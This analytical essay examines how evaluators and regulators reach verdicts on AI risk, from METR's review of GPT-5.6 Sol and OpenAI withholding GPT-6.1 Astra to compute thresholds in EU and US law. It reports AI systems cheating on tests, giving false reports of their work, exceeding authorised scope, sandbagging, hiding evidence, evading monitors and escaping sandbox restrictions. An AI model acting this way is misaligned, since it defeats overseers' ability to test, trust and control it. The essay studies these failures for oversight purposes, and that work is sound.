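Sol often cheated. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting a bug in the test environment and using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

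| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so the estimated horizon would be below, at or above 12 hours, depending on how the tester counts cheating.

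Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without it, and counting it as success assumes that the model would have succeeded. Dropping the runs in which it cheated assumes that it would have done about as well in them as it did in the honest ones. None of these assumptions is safe, because a model might cheat when a task is too hard for it or simply when cheating is quicker.

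Dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. That is why the middle interval is so wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still gave a yes-or-no verdict that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research. It based this verdict on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A poor measurement can support a verdict when the threshold is far away. For example, a doctor whose faulty monitor puts a patient's systolic pressure somewhere between 100 and 125 can still rule out hypertension. But METR's own tests could not show that the threshold was far away, and some of the evidence that did came from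 OpenAI, whose model METR was judging.

The best counting rule depends on what someone wants to know. METR's usual rule is sensible for measuring the ability to write software as instructed. For someone worried about cyberattacks, a model that breaks into its test environment has shown a relevant skill, which a zero for the task doesn't record. For someone judging misbehaviour, the cheating runs are the result of interest. METR believes that the cheating rate depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

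### A cut-off for an AI judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of runs, so developers often have a second AI model read and score each one. In Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, a judge model scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows a particular behaviour. One of the tool's main results is the share of runs that score 7 or more.

The table shows invented scores for how much two models deceived the user in ten runs each.

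| | Judge's scores | Average | Runs at 7 or above | Runs at 6 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.6 | 0% | 70% |
| Model B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 7, 8, 9 | 3.4 | 30% | 30% |

With a cut-off of 7, none of Model A's runs count as deceptive, while nearly a third of Model B's do. Model B looks better if we compare average scores or use a cut-off of 6. It would also look better at a cut-off of 7 if a slightly stricter judge added one point to every score, because seven of Model A's runs would then reach the cut-off.

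Either ranking could be right. If small misstatements do little harm and a flagrant lie can wreck a project, Model B is worse. If users rely on thousands of routine reports, Model A's frequent small misstatements may do more damage. The cut-off should therefore depend on how much harm the deception would do. A developer could also avoid much of the problem by publishing the whole distribution of scores, which takes no extra testing.

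The same issue affects a comparison in the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for "higher-severity" misbehaviour as Sol. The figure is encouraging about the worst misbehaviour, but it doesn't measure whether milder misbehaviour became rarer or more common. It would probably also change if OpenAI set the threshold for higher severity elsewhere.

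### What zero failures can prove

The cleanest possible test record is one with no misbehaviour at all. How much it proves depends on the number of tests.

Let *p* be the true chance that a model misbehaves in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean record would be a surprise, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. They solve

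(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in less than 0.3% of runs. If people use the model ten million times, this is compatible with anything from zero up to 30,000 incidents, since 3/*n* is an upper bound and not an estimate. To lower the bound to one expected incident in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. With no failures in 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's simulation, the bound would still be about 560 incidents.

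Whether 30,000 incidents would be acceptable depends on what they are. Most people would accept 30,000 slightly misleading summaries, but not 30,000 deleted databases. The same clean record can therefore be good enough evidence for one kind of misbehaviour and far too weak for another.

The calculation also makes three optimistic assumptions. The first is that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The second is that the tests resemble the tasks people will set. The third is that the model behaves the same way in tests as outside them, which is increasingly doubtful.

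### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises 900 of those 1,000 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 show how it ordinarily behaves. The bound is then 3/100, or 3%, which allows 300,000 incidents in ten million uses instead of 30,000. A tester who doesn't know which tests the model recognised can't calculate the bound.

METR found that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. It nevertheless found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught it and told METR, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Some incidents that OpenAI reported already suggested concealment, including the model's attempts to get another copy of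 itself to hide evidence.

This makes a falling rate of misbehaviour hard to interpret, because a developer would see the same fall whether the model had become better behaved or better at evading the monitors. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol, but also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, which is weaker evidence than if the model had done so unprompted.

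Some evaluators give a verdict anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations in which Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. But Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's team for this kind of test, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

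That seems right, because test awareness undermines a clean result more than a bad one. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one, but a model that attacks when it only suspects that nothing is real has accepted some chance of doing real harm.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was in a harder position than METR when it received early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment. METR could be more definite about Sol because its verdict concerned capability. A model's awareness of being tested matters less when testers are measuring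 its best performance, unless it deliberately underperforms.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it would not. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper's account of what went wrong in OpenAI's internal tests, which compared the model with GPT-6 Astra.

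GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own work and did not always report its actions to users accurately. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The model had improved in other respects. It wrote better and was better at completing multi-step tasks on its own, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

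The comparison with GPT-6 Astra gives only a rough idea of how badly GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, because testers disagree about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found in its tests that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Both findings can be true, since programming tasks and simulated attacks are different situations, but the meaning of "worse than GPT-6 Astra" depends on which situation the reader has in mind.

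### Persistence and permission

In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as partly a trade-off between keeping the model within scope and avoiding laziness when it "hits friction".

The two are closely related. A user who asks a model to fix a program doesn't want it to stop at the first error message. But a model can treat a security restriction much like an error message, since both keep it from finishing the task. OpenAI had already seen this in an earlier model built for long tasks. The models before it would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which a developer tests a model. This one often kept trying, sometimes outside the sandbox.

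Pauker and Kassirer's formula can also be used to decide when a model should stop and ask the user. Suppose going ahead without asking saves the user 1 point of trouble if they would have agreed. If they would have objected, opening a file does 4 points of harm and deleting a database does 999. The model should open the file without asking if it is more than 80% sure the user would agree, but delete the database only if it is more than 99.9% sure. A model that is 95% sure should open the file and ask about the database.

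So the right balance between persistence and asking permission depends on how dangerous the action is. A model could become both more persistent in harmless matters and more cautious in dangerous ones. A simple count of unauthorised actions would miss this change, because it would treat opening a file and deleting a database as one incident each.

Jain's trade-off explains less about the model's false reports, because working harder at a task doesn't require a model to misstate what it did. Training that rewards finished work may also reward claiming to have finished, but OpenAI said it still had to investigate the causes. The dishonesty also makes unauthorised actions harder to stop. If a model uses an outside service without permission and then gives a false report, the user may not find out in time to revoke its access.

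### Where was the bar?

Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The statement includes neither test scores nor the score needed to pass. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying the bar is "extremely high" for models OpenAI ships to users.

Academics who welcomed the decision also noticed that OpenAI had left important information unpublished. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by terms such as staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would think of selling, but added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. His comparison supports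 withholding the model, but engineers can measure how often brakes fail and how far a car travels before it stops, and comparable measurements are missing for the model.

Readers can't tell what kind of bar it was. It may have been relative, requiring a new model to behave at least as well as the last one. Such a rule is easy to apply and stops standards from slipping, but it would block a model slightly worse than an excellent predecessor and allow one slightly better than a terrible one. The bar may instead have been an absolute rate of misbehaviour, which OpenAI could have published. Or the decision may have been partly commercial. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

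The verdict also covered only release to users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it, and it did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. ITPro points out that most of OpenAI's recent incidents happened during internal testing rather than customer use. This weakens the case for treating release to users as the more dangerous step, although a lower standard for internal use makes sense if staff can watch the model closely.

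Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from what people intended. Between two of its 2026 system cards, the rating went from "very low" to "low". It is useful for readers to know that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but they can't tell by how much. If "very low" means one chance in 10,000 and "low" means one in 1,000, the risk has risen tenfold, but a small rise could also have moved it just past the boundary between the two ratings. The rating may also have changed because the evidence of safety was weaker, rather than because the model was worse. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain such ratings, but readers still need a range of probabilities to compare the risk with other dangers.

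### OpenAI's safety cases

On the day it announced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a different way of reaching such verdicts, called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from industries where failures can kill people.

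A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the model can't reach the internet. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the sandbox has no outside connection and that a monitor would catch an attempt to make one, and each would have its own test results. A critic can challenge any step in the argument, which a single score doesn't allow. A safety case also doesn't force very different kinds of evidence onto one scale. The disadvantage is that no particular result makes the argument fail, so someone still has to read it and say yes or no.

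OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, which can include cheating. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

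The procedure is more specific than the standard of proof. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

Giving several reviewers a veto makes a bad run less likely to get through. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of overlooking a fatal flaw, and judged independently, all three would overlook it only 2.7% of the time. In practice they read the same document and work for the same company, so they will tend to overlook the same things. Adding vetoes also blocks more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly blocked 10% of sound runs, the three together would block about 27%.

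Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI would want this safeguard. A model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

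The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which this blocks the run. A cut-off is sensible here because the other test results mean little if the model recognises tests too often. But a model that recognises tests without mentioning it would pass.

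As first published, the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of a finished model, so they would not have determined whether GPT-6.1 Astra was released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a wider system. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts slower releases as a result. Early in training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Later, as the model gets wider access, the model's own good behaviour matters more.

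Mowshowitz thinks that the guidelines, if OpenAI fully implemented them, would be far better than current practice, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about any approach that relies on listing known dangers. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. Counting attempts would substantially improve measurement, because successful breaches are rare and a developer that counted only those would learn about a dangerous tendency much later.

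### Should OpenAI be the judge?

Jackson, writing in the newsletter Transformer, agrees that OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but objects to the company making that decision itself. A company has strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also had to drop the model just before its annual developer event. Even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, its competitors may not. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

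Jackson credits OpenAI with acting against its own commercial interest by withholding Astra, and rejects the suspicion that the announcement was a publicity stunt, since investors seem to react badly to talk of unsafe models. But one decision is weak evidence about how a company judges in general, and outsiders are much less likely to hear about a model that only just passed, and perhaps shouldn't have, than about one that OpenAI publicly withholds. Jackson also complains that OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

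Barez, too, called for independent oversight and warned that companies might capture the regulation for their own benefit. An outside judge would also have a practical problem, because much of the best evidence is inside the company. METR says that testing a model shortly before release cannot establish whether it has merely learned to evade the monitors. Finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

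METR's report on Sol shows the extent of outside scrutiny by mid-2026. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, a version of the model without some of the usual restrictions, and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report. METR says it did not change any conclusion or soften its tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

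## Computing-power lines in AI law

METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol on terms it had negotiated with OpenAI, but a legislature that requires developers to test their models must specify which models the rule covers. The European Union and several American states decide this mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model.

### Why a law needs a line

OpenAI can weigh all its evidence before calling a model Critical because it is applying its own rule to itself. A company that risks a fine needs to know beforehand whether a legal duty applies, and a regulator has to prove that the duty applied before imposing the fine. If the law used a phrase like "significantly help", from Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold, the company and the regulator would argue over whether a model met it.

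The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers have to plan large training runs carefully, so they should know before a run finishes whether it will cross a computing-power line. A high line also exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concedes that most risks vary continuously, and describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

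It is hard to verify how much computing power a company used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU and the United States had relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The EU's regulator can demand records of computing resources and energy use, which should be enough to catch a company that reports only a tenth of the computing power it used, but perhaps not one that understates the figure by a fifth.

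### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

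The provider of any general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation. Systemic-risk status adds further duties, most of them in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*:

- notify the European Commission
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
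- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

Providers of free, open-source models lose their exemptions if a model has this status.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's training computation before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing-power line.

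When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and would usually try to show, for example with test scores, that the model is not among the most advanced. Good safeguards don't count as evidence that there is no risk, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end if it accepts them, but the provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

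The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The EU's line is therefore less rigid than Florida's old IQ rule, since other evidence can change the verdict on either side of the line.

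These duties began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrections and imposing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 101 of the Act caps fines for model providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The procedural rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, let a company see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing.

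The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security and outside testing and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

### Estimating the computation

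For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training computation *C*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

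Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the total reaches the 10²⁵ threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Training on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and training on 17 trillion takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. The two models would probably be almost equally capable, but the law presumes that only the second poses systemic risk.

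A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 26 days, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips achieve 50% of their top speed, and about 8.9 × 10²⁴ if they achieve 40%. Which side of the line the company was on would therefore depend on its measurement of that share.

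The guidelines accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ could therefore be on either side of the line. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that range corresponds to about 13 trillion to 24 trillion tokens.

Providers also have to decide which computation to count. If a company generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best ten, it should count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, as well as failed experiments whose only result was what its staff learned.

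### What the line misses

The EU counts further training by the same company toward its line of 10²⁵ operations, but treats training by another company differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could add almost 10²⁵, nearly enough to train a new model up to the line, without taking on those duties.

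Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. This can pass on some of the large model's ability with relatively little computation, and the guidelines let the developer leave out the computation that trained the large model. A small model could therefore be well below the line and more capable than would be expected from the computation counted for it, though the Commission could still designate it.

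The line also does not count computation at the time of use. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute rules and found that all of them depended on training and none attached a duty to computation at the time of use. It also points out that the EU Act's exceptions for internal use make such regulation harder. Those exceptions matter because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test.

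More efficient methods also weaken the link between training compute and ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was released later and was generally more capable. Ranking models by training compute can therefore put them in the wrong order of ability. Both of these models were very likely above the EU's line, but similar progress among smaller models could put a dangerous one below it.

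### The second verdict: is the risk acceptable?

A company may release a model with systemic-risk status. The computing-power line determines only who has to assess and reduce the risks, and someone still has to decide whether the risks are low enough.

The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, requires a company that signs it to make this second verdict by determining whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable before going ahead. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. The Code largely leaves each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so this judgement is much less precise than the computing-power line that determines who must make it.

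OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of human control. Staff compare a model's test results with levels chosen in advance, then make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The framework does not give a figure for acceptable risk.

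OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal requirements, and it is separate from the Preparedness Framework under which Astra was Critical. The legal document's definition of severe harm includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far less than the Preparedness Framework requires. The Preparedness Framework also doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds, so OpenAI can rate a model Critical however little computation its training took.

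The AI Office has begun to limit companies' use of the argument that a risk is acceptable because rival models already pose it. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, companies may rely on this "marginal risk" argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. OpenAI's clause on rivals left that judgement to OpenAI. The AI Office also wants companies to consider how people use a model after release, so the verdict can change.

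### California, New York and Illinois

American rules have mostly set the line ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure for reporting requirements, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act also use it. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 167 trillion tokens.

| | EU | California | New York |
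| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | No line | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

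In California, every developer above the computing line must report serious safety incidents, among other duties. Only those that also exceed the revenue line must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The computing total includes the developer's later training, even if that training started from an older model.

The revenue line protects companies that might struggle to afford the paperwork, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a powerful model before it had many customers. If two companies trained identical models and one earned $490 million while the other earned $510 million, only the second would have to publish a framework. In the EU, by contrast, a small company above the computing line has the same basic duties as a large one.

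Illinois also has legislation aimed at frontier developers, so a company that operates across the United States may have to check several state definitions as well as the European one.

### Do developers stay under the line?

There is no well-documented public case of a developer keeping a model small to avoid one of these laws. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent way to tell whether companies were avoiding the thresholds through distillation, later training or splitting up a training run.

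The companies with the strongest models have little reason to stay below 10²⁵ operations, because they would give up far more than compliance costs. A medium-sized company whose next model would be just above the line has more reason to, and the 30% margin gives it some room to underreport. If its true figure were 1.2 × 10²⁵, it could report 9.5 × 10²⁴ and still be within the margin, but reporting an estimate it didn't believe would break the rules.

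Researchers could look for avoidance by plotting the training computation of many models. An unusual cluster just below 10²⁵, with a gap just above, would be suspicious, especially if it appeared only after the law took effect. But companies often don't publish the reliable figures this would require. Even with those figures, researchers could not be certain, just as no one could tell from the Dutch insurance figures how many patients had been given a new diagnosis to keep their cover.

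### Moving the line or replacing it

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's line within months. The line reflects the technology of 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which would make it 64 times as large after three years. The line once separated the leading models from the rest, but it now includes models far behind them.

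France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. A May 2026 copy of the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but in July it was still 10²⁵ in the official text.

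Whether to raise the computing-power line depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it should rise as those models use more computation. There is much less reason to raise it if it is meant to identify models that could do serious harm. A model that could help with a cyberattack in 2023 doesn't become harmless because a better one exists. More efficient training also lets developers reach the same ability with less computation, which would argue for lowering the line. Better defences could argue for raising it, but the number of operations doesn't measure them.

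The Commission can add test scores and other indicators to the computing line. These would be closer to what the law is meant to address, but companies would find it harder to predict before training whether a duty would apply, and a model might deliberately underperform on the tests. The change also seems unlikely to come soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made reviewing the computing line a priority for the year but gave less priority to work on systemic-risk criteria.

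Proposals for international agreements would also restrict other kinds of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them, four of which include numerical limits. Their limits on total training, above which nobody could train a model, ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model, which would address part of the gap in the EU's rules. Two would limit how fast a group of chips can calculate, so that a secret training run would take longer.

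*Beyond Training* recommends keeping training computation as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, but not relying on it to govern what happens after training. Companies could still work out in advance whether they need to contact the regulator, which is the main advantage of using training computation. After this screen, the regulator would need evidence about the model itself. The AI Office can already run its own evaluation when a company's answers are insufficient.

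## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The computing-power thresholds are the last of the eight cases. The table compares all eight on the five questions that had fairly clear answers for hypertension.

| Case | What was measured | Who needed the verdict | Where the line was | What happened near it | What the verdict hid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSM diagnoses | Symptoms, against a list of criteria | Clinicians, insurers, courts, schools | Usually a minimum number of symptoms | Clinicians often disagreed, especially about depression | Severity, and symptoms outside the diagnosis |
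| Treating depression | PHQ-9 score, 0 to 27 | Doctor and patient | 10 for a positive screen, 16 for NICE's "more severe" group | An interview, or a different result after a bad week | Which treatment would help |
| Insurance and benefits | Fit with an accepted diagnosis | Insurers and public agencies | A diagnostic code that the plan covers | Some clinicians recorded another diagnosis | How much the patient needed care |
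| Death penalty | IQ and everyday skills | Courts | An IQ of about 70 | Courts heard other evidence | Degrees of disability and of blame |
| Anthropic and biological weapons | Help towards making a weapon | Anthropic, and the governments and rivals it hoped to persuade | The phrase "significantly help" | Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution | Whether tests had shown a danger or only failed to exclude one |
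| GPT-6 Astra | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | OpenAI and its customers | Attacks on "many" well-protected systems | Stricter controls while testing continued | How far above the line the model was |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty and staying within scope | OpenAI | An unpublished bar | OpenAI withheld the model | How often it misbehaved, and how badly |
| Computing-power laws | Operations used in training | Regulators and developers | 10²⁵ in the EU, 10²⁶ in California and New York | EU providers could contest the presumption | What the model can do |

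Psychiatric thresholds are mostly numerical, while AI thresholds are mostly described in words. The only numerical AI threshold is for training computation, which Koessler and colleagues call a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to measure.

### One label for several decisions

A diagnosis of depression can affect whether an insurer pays, whether a doctor prescribes and whether a patient gets into a drug trial. A mistake has different consequences in each case, so each decision has its own threshold.

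Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrated the problem with a doctor and a vet who are deciding whether to use a batch of polio vaccine. To use invented numbers, suppose tests leave a 1% chance that the batch contains live virus. If infecting a child is a thousand times as bad as vaccinating one is good, the doctor should refuse the batch. If infecting a pet monkey is only ten times as bad as vaccinating it is good, the vet should use it. A laboratory that declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe" therefore gives one of them bad advice. Applying the stricter standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because the vet would then throw away useful vaccine.

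AI developers have the same problem. A Critical rating at OpenAI affects how the company protects the model's weights, how its own staff may use the model, and what safeguards the model needs before release. Anthropic's ASL-3 covered misuse and theft, and its filters also blocked many biologists, who are in the position of Jeffrey's vet. OpenAI's staged access to Astra is a partial solution because it sets different limits for different users.

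The evidence that one label serves several decisions is as good for AI as for psychiatry, but the harm this does is much harder to estimate for AI. A clinic that used one PHQ-9 cut-off for two treatments could estimate how many patients it would treat wrongly, because the questionnaire's accuracy has been measured in tens of thousands of people. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model.

### Measurement error near the line

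Random error can change a verdict only if the score is fairly close to the cutoff. This applies to a computing estimate with a 30% margin of error as much as to an IQ score of 71. But for Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold, neither the cutoff nor the error has been given a number, so the width of the range where error could change the verdict is a guess.

Other kinds of error, such as deliberate underperformance, can change a verdict even when the true score is far from the cutoff. On a test with a standard error of 3 points, a man with a true IQ of 85 would score 70 only if his result fell five standard errors below his true score. This practically never happens by chance, but he could easily do it on purpose. Likewise, a model that deliberately underperforms could appear far below a threshold when it is actually far above it.

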